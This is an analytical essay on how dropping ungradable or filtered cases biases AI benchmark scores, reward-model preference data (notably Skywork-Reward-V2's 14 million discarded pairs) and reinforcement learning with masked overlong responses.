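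The average in that test was 47.3%, compared with 34.6% for wins and ties on OpenAI's leaderboard. Bad grades on 12 tasks could account for at most 5.5 points of the 12.7-point difference, and the timeout for at most half a point. The rest must come from something else, such as sampling error, different tools for the tested model, or the automated grader giving higher grades than experts on ordinary tasks.

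### Which tasks the agreement figures describe

To check the grader, Patwardhan and colleagues compared its verdicts with the experts'. A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is the expert's verdict and *A* the automated grader's, then

**agreement = average of (1 − |*H* − *A*|)**

Two graders who choose opposite winners count as having no agreement, and if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie, they count as half agreeing. The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would score 50%, so the automated grader beat chance by about three quarters as much as the experts did.

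Both figures exclude the 12 tasks and any deliverable on which the automated grader had a system error or returned no valid score, so they describe agreement only on the gradable part of the other 208 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how many deliverables were lost to errors, so it is unknown how much of those 208 tasks the figures cover.

Leaving out the 12 tasks makes little difference to the overall comparison. If the errors are ignored and every task counts equally, the worst-case bounds on the grader's agreement across all 220 tasks are 62.1% and 67.6%. But the 65.7% agreement on the other 208 tasks does not measure how well the grader would judge a film soundtrack or a program written in Java.

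The 65.7% agreement figure also depends on which models did the work. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose deliverables are easier to tell apart from a professional's, and lower for capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement to models' tendency to favour their own outputs. A developer who uses the grader to compare two strong OpenAI models should expect agreement below 65.7%.

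### The occupations that lose most

Three of the 12 excluded tasks belong to software developers. Testing this work properly would require running other languages and downloading external packages. Each occupation has five public tasks, so an automated score for software developers that follows the exclusion rule is based on two. The grader covers 94.5% of tasks overall and 40% for this occupation.

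The list of limitations doesn't name the occupations behind the other nine tasks. Its references to music and non-voice sounds suggest that they may include audio and film work.

Experts graded all 220 tasks, including the 12 the automated grader could not grade. Comparing the models' expert-graded results on those 12 tasks with their results on the other 208 would measure the selection bias from excluding them. Patwardhan and colleagues break down their results by sector, occupation, file type and task length, but don't report this comparison.

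The results by file type give a reason to expect some effect. GPT-5 did best on pure text deliverables, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other type. Removing tasks with other file types would therefore tend to favor GPT-5 over Claude. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so file type may not be the cause of the difference. This hardly matters for selection bias, since dropping the tasks removes both the file type and the occupation.

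### Later studies that used fewer tasks

Other researchers have since removed tasks from GDPval, and not always because of the judge. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, introduced WorkForge, a system that creates office tasks for training AI agents. The researchers tested agents on 201 of the 220 GDPval tasks, excluding 19 they classed as multimodal.

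The paper lists all 19 tasks that the automated grader could not grade. They include four of the five tasks for film and video editors, three for audio and video technicians, and two each for private detectives and real estate sales agents. The other eight came from eight different occupations, including pharmacists, nurse practitioners and mechanical engineers.

The list of excluded tasks contains no software development tasks, so the 201 remaining tasks include the three that OpenAI's grader couldn't test. The WorkForge researchers therefore did not simply adopt OpenAI's exclusions. They call the remaining tasks "text-only" but don't explain why they excluded the others. The judge may have been unable to handle audio and video, or the limit may have come from the tested models or from Claude Code, the software the models worked through. This evidence doesn't establish that the judge was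 the reason. "Text-only" is also a loose description, since 371 of the scoring criteria for these tasks concern visual quality or layout.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only 133 tasks in *Verify by Doing*. In their method, an agent attempts a task several times while an evaluator uses tools to inspect the results, and both revise their instructions as they go. A separate judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the final deliverable.

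Lin and colleagues kept tasks that their text and document tools supported. These tools handle spreadsheet contents, document structure, measurable formatting and editable charts. The agent and its evaluator work with them, so this requirement reflects a limit of the system under test. Each task also needed available reference material, which probably reflects a limit on grading, because GPT-5.6 Sol grades against official scoring criteria and the experts' own deliverables. Both limits therefore seem to have excluded tasks, but Lin and colleagues don't say how many each removed.

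The 133 tasks cover all nine sectors but only 41 of the 44 occupations, and the remaining occupations have an average of just over three tasks each. Lin and colleagues did not use any method's scores to choose the tasks, which rules out the most damaging kind of selection, keeping the tasks on which their own method did well.

Descriptions of a filter can also mislead. *ARCANE* (2025), a study of agents guided by learned scoring criteria, removed tasks with unsupported file types, including audio, Photoshop and CAD files. That left 219 tasks, so it apparently removed only one of the tasks OpenAI published, while the WorkForge researchers removed 19. *ARCANE*'s agents had to produce files that its evaluators could check, so the limit on file types may apply to both agents and evaluators. The study used 175 tasks for training and the other 44 for evaluation.

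### Why the scores can't be compared

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a version of GDPval that uses all 220 tasks, but its scores can't be compared with OpenAI's. A panel of AI judges compares deliverables in pairs, and the results become chess-style Elo ratings, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600.

| Source | Tasks | Reason for exclusions | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
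| Patwardhan and colleagues, expert grading | 220 | None | Share of wins and ties against a professional |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, check of the automated grader | 208 | The grader's limits | Agreement with experts |
| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* | 201 | "Multimodal" tasks; source of the limit unclear | Score on a list of criteria |
| Lin and colleagues | 133 | Tools of the agent and its evaluator; available references | Average score on a list of criteria |
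| Artificial Analysis | 220 | None | Elo rating from AI judges |

The type of score matters as much as the number of tasks. In the WorkForge study, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 91.0 on the official criteria. A deliverable can meet 91% of the criteria and still lose to a better one, so this score doesn't show that the model nearly always beats human professionals, and it can't be compared directly with the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1.

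Even two scores based on the official criteria can be far apart. With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.6 on the 201 tasks in the WorkForge study, while a version of the same model scored 70.8 on the 133 tasks used by Lin and colleagues. The restriction of the 133 tasks to text and documents suggests that they are all among the 201. If so, task selection alone can't explain the gap, because the other 68 tasks would need to average 109 out of 100. Some of the gap must then come from the model version, the judging or the test conditions. For example, the WorkForge researchers allowed agents 300 turns per task, whereas Lin and colleagues allowed 28 responses.

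Comparisons within each study are safer because every model or method faced the same tasks. Training on WorkForge data raised one model's score by 28.1 points on the 201 tasks. Even in the worst case for the missing 19, the improvement across all 220 would be 17 points. The method in *Verify by Doing* led its closest rival without external feedback by 2.3 points on the 133 tasks. With 87 tasks missing, that lead is almost no evidence about the full set, and Lin and colleagues claim it only for their selected tasks.

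### Counting an unresolved grade as a failure

Lin and colleagues kept ungraded cases in the two other benchmarks in their study, AutomationBench (600 office workflow tasks) and τ³ Banking (97 customer service tasks). A task with an unresolved grade earns no pass credit but stays in the denominator. This rule does not apply to their GDPval score, which is an average over all 133 selected tasks.

The rule keeps the denominator the same for every method, so no method can raise its score by producing work that the grader can't assess. It is clearly right when the agent is at fault, for example when it uses up its allowed responses before finishing.

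When the grader is at fault, the same rule counts good work as bad. The score is then the worst-case lower bound, so any error the rule introduces makes the score too low.

Applying this rule to the tasks that OpenAI marked ungradable would give a model a score of 40% in software development even if it beat the professional on all five tasks, because the grader can't properly test three of them. Dropping those three would give the correct score of 100%, but based on only two tasks.

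If the grader fails on the same tasks for every model, as with OpenAI's 12, the ranking doesn't change. Counting those 12 as zeros would lower scores of 60% and 50% on the 208 gradable tasks to 56.7% and 47.3%, slightly narrowing the gap. Failures that differ between models are more serious. A model could lose points because of the grader's tools if it writes software in an unusual language, or delivers a video where another model delivers a slide deck.

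Unresolved grades can particularly affect results on small benchmarks. On τ³ Banking, the method in *Verify by Doing* passed 49.5% of tasks and its closest rival without external feedback passed 45.4%, a difference of about four tasks per run. Four extra unresolved grades on work that deserved to pass could create or erase such a lead. The risk is probably small on τ³ Banking, because the benchmark checks the final state of a database and the agent's actions, which leaves less room for grader failure than judging a film or a slide deck.

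## Fourteen million preference pairs set aside by AI filters

AI models also remove cases they can easily score. Developers building training data often ask a model which response in a preference pair is better, and drop the pair if the model contradicts the existing label. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources, filtered them this way, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million they kept. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) ranks these as the strongest small public reward models of their type, so the choice of pairs probably affects many other projects.

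The filters dropped the other 14 million pairs because labels and models disagreed, not because a judge failed to answer. They selected pairs based on the models' verdicts, so the pairs they kept necessarily differ from those they dropped. Dropping pairs helps a reward model if their labels were wrong, but if the labels were right and the pairs were hard for the filtering models, it removes the most useful training examples.

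### The rule for keeping a pair

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and involved people. Language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and what a good response would need. Annotators then labelled some of the pairs, with search engines and language models to help them. Liu and colleagues used these "gold" labels to test a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs. For each gold pair, they calculated

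**p = σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)**

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *p* was 0.5 or less, the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly, and the software fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. If *p* was higher, it fetched 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, so a confident correct ranking brought in only one. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team went through this cycle eight times.

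The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model gave a pair a *p* above 0.5, the AI judges did not need to look at it. *p* exceeds 0.5 whenever the chosen response scores higher, even by a tiny margin, so this threshold does not test confidence. If the best model disagreed with the label, the AI judges labelled the pair again. The gold model also had to agree with the original label.

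| Gold reward model | Best reward model | AI judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees | Not needed | Kept |
| Agrees with label | Disagrees | Agree | Kept |
| Agrees with label | Disagrees | Disagree | Discarded |
| Disagrees with label | Either | Either | Discarded |

The gold model can therefore veto a pair even if the best model and all the judges agree with the label. The paper isn't fully consistent about this. One passage describes keeping every pair that passes the best model's check, and an appendix describes a filter that requires both reward models to agree. The table follows the version that Liu and colleagues give twice.

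In the first stage, Liu and colleagues discarded some pairs because an annotator could not tell which response was better. In some of these pairs, both responses asked for clarification of a vague question and differed only in phrasing. They don't report how many pairs they discarded for this reason.

### The evidence that filtering removes noise

Unfiltered data barely helped in this project. On an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better reward model than the one the team started with. Curated data kept improving the results, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

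The table below gives average benchmark scores during the first stage. "Flipped" means the team put discarded pairs back with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
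| Filtered by AI only | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI only, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Much of the benefit came from people. In a separate test of the first round, human curation raised the score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. The 0.1 figure slightly understates the value of AI-only filtering, which led unfiltered data by two points after eight rounds. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples gained 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. Annotators who followed the full protocol with external tools improved the reward model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

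Liu and colleagues also had people check random samples of the second stage's decisions. People agreed with the original label on 86% of the kept pairs, and with the flipped label on 92% of the pairs the filter had marked for flipping. If those rates held for all 40 million pairs, people would agree with only about 59% of the original labels, which is not much better than chance. That would explain why adding more of them helped so little.

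Other datasets have the same problem to a lesser degree. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of open preference datasets, found that a reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories, and recommended filtering. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels in a sample of 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-labelled preferences.

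Two other filters produced large gains with far less data. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, used model responses to filter 20,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The method, RIP, kept a prompt only if its worst response was longer and scored higher than the median worst response, and the gap between best and worst was smaller than the median gap. It dropped 77% of the prompts. After direct preference optimization on the rest, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 57.8%, compared with 48.4% after training on all 20,000. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 54.3% to 67.7%. Most of the other filters the researchers tried lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain.

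In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 120,000 human-labelled pairs, then kept the pairs with the largest gaps between its scores for the two responses. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it to train Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time when the reward model was trained on 60% of the pairs, and 80.1% when it was trained on all of them. Random subsets reached at most 80.5%. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps had accuracy below 50%.

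### Filters that disagree about what noise is

RIP keeps pairs with small gaps, while the preference-difference filter keeps pairs with large ones. This is partly because the pairs were made differently. In RIP's main experiment, both responses came from the same model, so a large gap suggests that the prompt was vague enough to produce very different answers. In a human-labelled pair, a small gap suggests that the label could easily have gone the other way. But RIP also raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% on a human-scored dataset, so how the pairs were made can't fully explain the difference. RIP also uses two other criteria, which may account for much of the improvement.

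The preference-difference filter also conflicts with the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, because it ignores which response scored higher. It therefore keeps a pair when the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* filter would usually discard that pair, but it keeps a near-tie if the models score the chosen response slightly higher.

A third approach drops some pairs even when the label is right. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) compared each chosen response with a new one from the model being trained, and removed the pair if a reward model scored the new one higher. They reasoned that direct preference optimization does harm if the chosen response is worse than what the model already writes.

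All of these filters improved the measured results, but they can't all be identifying noise in general. Each removes the pairs that are unhelpful for a particular dataset and training method, as judged by particular benchmarks.

Such benchmarks can overlook changes in safety, as the three used in RIP do, because they measure general ability. RIP classed a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined for safety reasons in at least one of three answers. By this test, 12.3% of the original prompts, or about 2,450, were unsafe, and none remained after filtering. RIP removes prompts whose worst responses are short and score low. The worst responses to unsafe prompts tend to be like this, perhaps because many are refusals. RIP suggests that removing these prompts could make the model safer, but it also means that the model gets no practice in handling borderline requests. The paper leaves safety tests to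 future work, so the filtering could make the model either more or less safe.

RIP's limit on the gap also removed many questions about coding, software and other technical subjects. Yu and colleagues say these prompts were "not necessarily low-quality". They suspect they were not specific enough to be useful for training, but did not test this.

The preference-difference filter worked best when it kept 40% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues believe results got worse below that range because the remaining pairs were so clear-cut that the reward model learned an oversimplified idea of what people prefer.

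### What the discarded pool held

After discarding 14 million pairs, Liu and colleagues flipped the labels on pairs from this pool and added them back. They released the result as an experimental version of their 8-billion-parameter reward model. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the version trained on the 26 million kept pairs.

| Benchmark | 26 million kept pairs | With flipped pairs added |
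|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench v2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| RM-Bench, average | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 86.5 | 93.5 |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a good answer from a subtly wrong one. In the hard split, the wrong answer has the more attractive style, so a reward model that relies on style will get it wrong. The score rose by seven points on this split and by 0.6 on the easy one. The easy split's limited room to improve doesn't account for the difference, because errors fell by about half on the hard split, from 13.5% to 6.5%, and by only a fifth on the easy one, from 3.0% to 2.4%.

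The experiment can't establish that the filters had thrown out the hard cases and that putting them back caused the gain. It is a single release, and it used more data. Liu and colleagues don't say how many flipped pairs they added, though the "40M" in the model's name suggests most of the 14 million, which would be up to 54% more than the original model had. They also changed the labels when they put the pairs back. The gain could therefore come from the added data, the corrected labels, the recovery of hard cases, or a mixture of these.

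Quantity alone is the least likely of these explanations, because the uncurated pairs had helped so little. The first-stage results point towards corrected labels. Adding flipped pairs raised the score by 2 to 5.2 points in every round with human guidance, but with AI-only filtering it made almost no difference and often lowered the score slightly. If seeing hard pairs were enough, flipping should have helped in both cases, but it helped only when the filter was good at spotting wrong labels.

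The effects of label correction and hard cases may also be difficult to separate. Over 99% of the dataset has prompts or responses written by language models, and AI models labelled many of the pairs. If those models tended to favour a polished style, the wrong labels would be concentrated on pairs in which the worse response looked better. Training on the corrected labels would then teach a model the same skill that the hard split tests. This is a guess, but it could easily be checked by comparing the style of the responses in the kept and discarded pairs.

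A cleaner experiment would compare three additions of equal size: discarded pairs with their original labels, discarded pairs with flipped labels, and newly curated ordinary pairs. Splitting the flipped pairs by difficulty would then show whether the hard ones contribute more. Liu and colleagues also did not report training a language model with the experimental reward model, so it is unknown whether its higher scores lead to better behaviour.

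### Why the pairs were removed

Liu and colleagues write that "not all discarded preference pairs are incorrect or useless" and that bias is unavoidable when language models and reward models do the filtering. They call the benefit of the flipped pairs purely empirical and say they lacked the budget to examine the pool rigorously. They leave it to future research to explain why and how the pipeline removed particular pairs.

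In the paper's human check, people sided with the original label on 8% of the flipped pairs, which suggests that about 1.1 million of the 14 million discarded labels were right and that flipping made them wrong. People also rejected 14% of the kept labels they checked, which would be about 3.6 million overall. Both estimates are rough because the paper doesn't give its sample sizes.

The mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. On pairs with human labels, the project's best AI labelling method agreed with people on 93% of objective questions and 84% of subjective ones, so its error rate was more than twice as high on the subjective questions. Annotators also gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy, which left the gold model with fewer examples of the rest. About a quarter of the pairs are subjective. The share is probably higher in the discarded pool, but the paper does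 not break that pool down by topic or type.

For subjective pairs, a label that contradicts the reward model may record a real minority preference rather than an error, as disagreements between annotators can. Dropping the pair removes that preference from the data, and flipping the label replaces the preference with its opposite. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

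Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes. If they all share an error, the filter will discard the pairs that could correct it. Liu and colleagues tested filters built from two older reward models from their own series. Individually, the two matched people on 69% and 72% of kept pairs. Requiring both to agree gave 71%, no better than the stronger model alone. The gold model reached 84% on its own, and combining it with the best model gave the final 86%. Human labels improved the filter's accuracy far more than adding models did.

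### Later tests of contested pairs

Researchers were dropping weak preferences before AI filters existed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues left out ties and the weakest human preferences when they trained an assistant in 2022. Several recent studies have tested whether contested or nearly tied pairs are worth keeping, but they used other datasets, so they don't establish what the 14 million pairs contained.

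*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots for social conversation, provides the most direct comparison. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers trained reward models either on only the unanimous pairs or on every pair with one of its three labels picked at random. On a test set of unanimous pairs, one type of reward model scored 70.9% with unanimous training data and 71.0% with random labels. Another type scored 72.9% and 72.5%, respectively. Dropping the contested pairs made almost no difference. The researchers caution that their labels measured how engaging a reply was, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

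Preference pairs that harm one kind of training can help another. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had nearly equal AI ratings. Direct preference optimization does badly on such pairs and can make both responses less likely. The researchers first did ordinary preference training on the other pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred responses in the nearly equal pairs. This gave a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for standard training on all the pairs. Discarding the nearly equal pairs by stopping after the first stage also gave a lower win rate than imitation did.

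The method's results are mixed, though. On Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, the same model scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for standard training. The results also depend heavily on how many pairs count as difficult. When the researchers treated about half of the dataset as difficult, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly that of the model before preference training.

Another option is to keep suspect pairs but give them less weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes this approach and warns that filtering out inconsistent annotations "may discard valid signal along with noise". *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. With this information, it matched a standard reward model's RewardBench score using about 30% fewer pairs.

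*PLC-DPO* estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects for it during training. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, the method rated a flipped pair as more suspect than an untouched one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is good enough for adjusting weights, but a filter that dropped every suspect pair would also discard many correct labels.

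Some developers now treat disagreement as a reason to keep a case. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) collected answers from four models and kept only the questions on which they disagreed, because such questions are often complex and informative. Others still discard cases with conflicting judgments. *MIRA* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses votes from three automatic measures and excludes any video with both a vote for and a vote against.

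Few projects publish enough to show what a filter removed. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million pairs about the use of software tools, lists how many pairs each rule removed. The largest group consists of pairs in which the rejected response scored the same as the reference answer, so there was no preference to learn. The second largest consists of pairs with more than 30 words of free text in the chosen response, which the scoring method could not compare reliably. These pairs may be perfectly good and were removed only because of the scorer's limits. A single total, like the 14 million in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, would not separate these two kinds of removal.

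## Responses cut off before they can be graded in reinforcement learning

Developers can also drop cases during reinforcement learning, after the model has responded to a prompt. If a response reaches the length limit before it is complete, the grader may have no final answer to check. Developers often leave such responses out of the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, so that they have no direct effect on the model. This practice is called overlong filtering, or masking.

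The grader in these experiments is usually a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on code, not an AI judge. But training still leaves out the responses without a usable grade, which are the longest ones. The evidence is more direct than for most of the earlier cases, because researchers have compared models trained with and without masking. Training can also change how many responses go missing, because the model writes them itself. This complication doesn't arise when developers drop long prompts before training.

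### Comparing responses within a group

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

**advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when most of its group has failed.

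Suppose a model writes eight responses to a math problem. Three are correct and earn a reward of 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and three reach the length limit. The advantages depend on how the software treats those last three.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Each correct response | Each wrong response | Each cut-off response | Sum of advantages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
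| Count as failures, then mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | Not used | +2.32 |
| Remove before calculating | +0.82 | −1.22 | Not used | 0 |

If the cut-off responses are masked after the advantages are calculated, they still lower the group's mean from 3/5 to 3/8. This gives the correct responses larger advantages, but training doesn't directly make the cut-off responses less likely. The remaining advantages sum to more than zero, so on balance training makes responses like the five finished ones more likely, which indirectly pushes the model to finish.

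A short calculation gives the size of this pressure. Let *c* be the chance that a response finishes and *q* the chance that a finished response is correct, and ignore the division by the standard deviation. The model can improve its reward by raising either one. The pressure to raise *c* is proportional to:

- *q*, if cut-off responses count as failures
- *q* × (1 − *c*), if the software masks them after calculating the advantages
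- 0, if it removes them before calculating the advantages

In the example, *c* is 5/8, so masking keeps 3/8 of the pressure to finish. When few responses reach the limit, masking keeps almost none of that pressure.

### Why masking helped at 8K and hurt at 32K

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. They first penalised cut-off responses, but suspected that this confused the model by punishing sound reasoning just for being too long. Masking these responses, which excludes them from the training loss, made training more stable and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

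They measured this gain by adding masking to basic GRPO, before making any of their other changes. All the changes together brought the score to 50%. One was a length penalty that rises from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

Later results were mixed. The developers of Skywork-OR1, a series of open reasoning models, saw no clear benefit from masking, though they tested it only with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K. At each stage, they tried both masking cut-off responses and giving them a negative reward, starting from the same model.

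Masking helped notably at 8K, less at 16K and almost not at all at 24K, and it hurt at 32K. The table gives accuracy after the 32K stage, with each test answer limited to either 32K or 64K tokens. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Masked, 32K answers | Penalised, 32K answers | Masked, 64K answers | Penalised, 64K answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
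| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on AIME are small. Repeated tests of a single model on AIME 2024 would give averages with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. But the penalised model was ahead in all eight comparisons, including by about three points on LiveCodeBench v6.

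Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of noise. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of responses ran over the limit, and penalising all of them would have punished a lot of good reasoning. A higher limit reduces this noise, and the penalty usefully makes the model more concise.

The limit at test time probably matters too. The tests allowed 32K tokens, so many responses that ran out of room in the 8K stage could have finished and been correct in the test, which made the penalty unfair. In the 32K stage, a response that didn't finish in training would also have failed the test, so the penalty was accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalised model was still ahead when both models could write 64K tokens. Work on DeepCoder, an earlier open coding model, had led its developers to expect the opposite, that masking would help a model use a longer limit.

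Other things besides the length limit also changed between stages. By the fourth stage, the model had been through three rounds of training and was working mostly on hard problems, either of which could affect how useful masking is. The disagreement with Skywork-OR1 at 8K remains unexplained. Perhaps fewer of that model's responses reached the limit.

### Does the model still learn to finish?

The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, argues against masking cut-off responses, whatever the length limit. Nobody removes overlong responses when people use the model, so a model trained only on finished responses has trained on the wrong distribution. As kalomaze writes, "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so masking also removes more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones.

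This objection is right that discarding cut-off responses removes the direct pressure to finish. In GRPO some indirect pressure remains, because the cut-off responses still lower the group's mean reward. kalomaze acknowledges that the software calculates the advantages before discarding these responses, and counts this as a further bias. It is a bias, but one towards finishing.

*EasyPPO* (2026) tested what happens without that indirect pressure. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model, the critic, predicts the reward. The model that writes the responses, called the actor, learns from how far each reward differs from the prediction. With no masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When the researchers masked cut-off responses for both actor and critic, the share of cut-off responses rose towards 100%. Masking them only for the actor gave the most stable training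 and the highest overall score.

The formula above explains the failure. A critic trained only on finished responses learns to predict their average reward, so finishing no longer brings a higher reward than predicted, on average. This is the PPO equivalent of removing the cut-off responses before calculating the advantages. During the failed run, the average reward of the finished responses went up. Because of this selection bias, anyone who looked only at those responses would have seen steady improvement in a model that had almost stopped finishing its answers.

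kalomaze's own evidence is weaker. It comes from Open-R1, a Hugging Face project whose team called masking essential for stability, then found that rewards rose while test scores got worse. The team later reported that the problem went away when it raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. To kalomaze, the team's graphs look less reassuring than that, but the post concedes that there are too many confounding variables to prove that masking was at fault. The post also quotes the documentation of verl, the software behind *DAPO*, according to which most of that paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlapped with the gradual length penalty.

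*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) restates the case for masking, which is that a penalty applies to every token in the response, including correct steps before the limit. With enough cut-off responses, the model learns to avoid reasoning that was going well. kalomaze would accept this noise and keep the responses as failures, or use a gradual length penalty without masking. That seems reasonable if the training limit matches the limit in deployment, where a response with no answer is a failure however good its reasoning. If training uses a much shorter limit to save computing power, the case for masking is stronger.

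Two further experiments from 2026 suggest that a model needs at least some exposure to its long failures. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), masking every cut-off response from a coding model made performance rise quickly and then fall. The researchers also tried masking a set proportion of the cut-off responses that hadn't given a wrong answer and weren't repeating themselves. They checked for repetition by comparing a response's last 128 tokens with the 128 before. This partial masking was more stable than masking all or none, and ended with higher performance. Outputs still grew longer, and masking 30% lengthened them about as fast as masking everything.

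Masking doesn't always make responses longer. In the 8K stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which presumably used masking, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce a method for shortening responses. The method samples 16 responses to each prompt and trains on only the 8 shortest. Both small models in the experiment ended up writing longer responses than they did with ordinary training. The researchers suspect that discarding the longer responses stopped the models from learning from long wrong answers. The method seemed to work early in training only because the software calculated the average length after removing the longer half.

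Cut-off responses can also complicate the final evaluation. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. The models trained with GRPO wrote more, so 1.3% to 10.3% of their test responses hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, compared with at most 3.3% for the simpler method. The researchers counted these as wrong. Even if only the simpler method's cut-off responses were counted as correct, the worst case for GRPO, GRPO would still be ahead by 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points. On problems unlike the training data, 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses hit the limit, and the researchers drew no conclusion about which method was better there.

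### Prompts on which every attempt fails

Group training can lose an entire prompt as well as single responses. If all eight attempts at a prompt fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* drops these prompts and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. This change had the largest effect of any in the paper, raising the AIME score from 42% to 50%.

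Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical argument for going further. Let *p* be the model's chance of solving a prompt, and β the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure how much there is to learn by the distance between the starting model and the best model this penalty allows, and state that

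**distance ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 2β²**

The right-hand side is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, which suggests training on prompts of medium difficulty.

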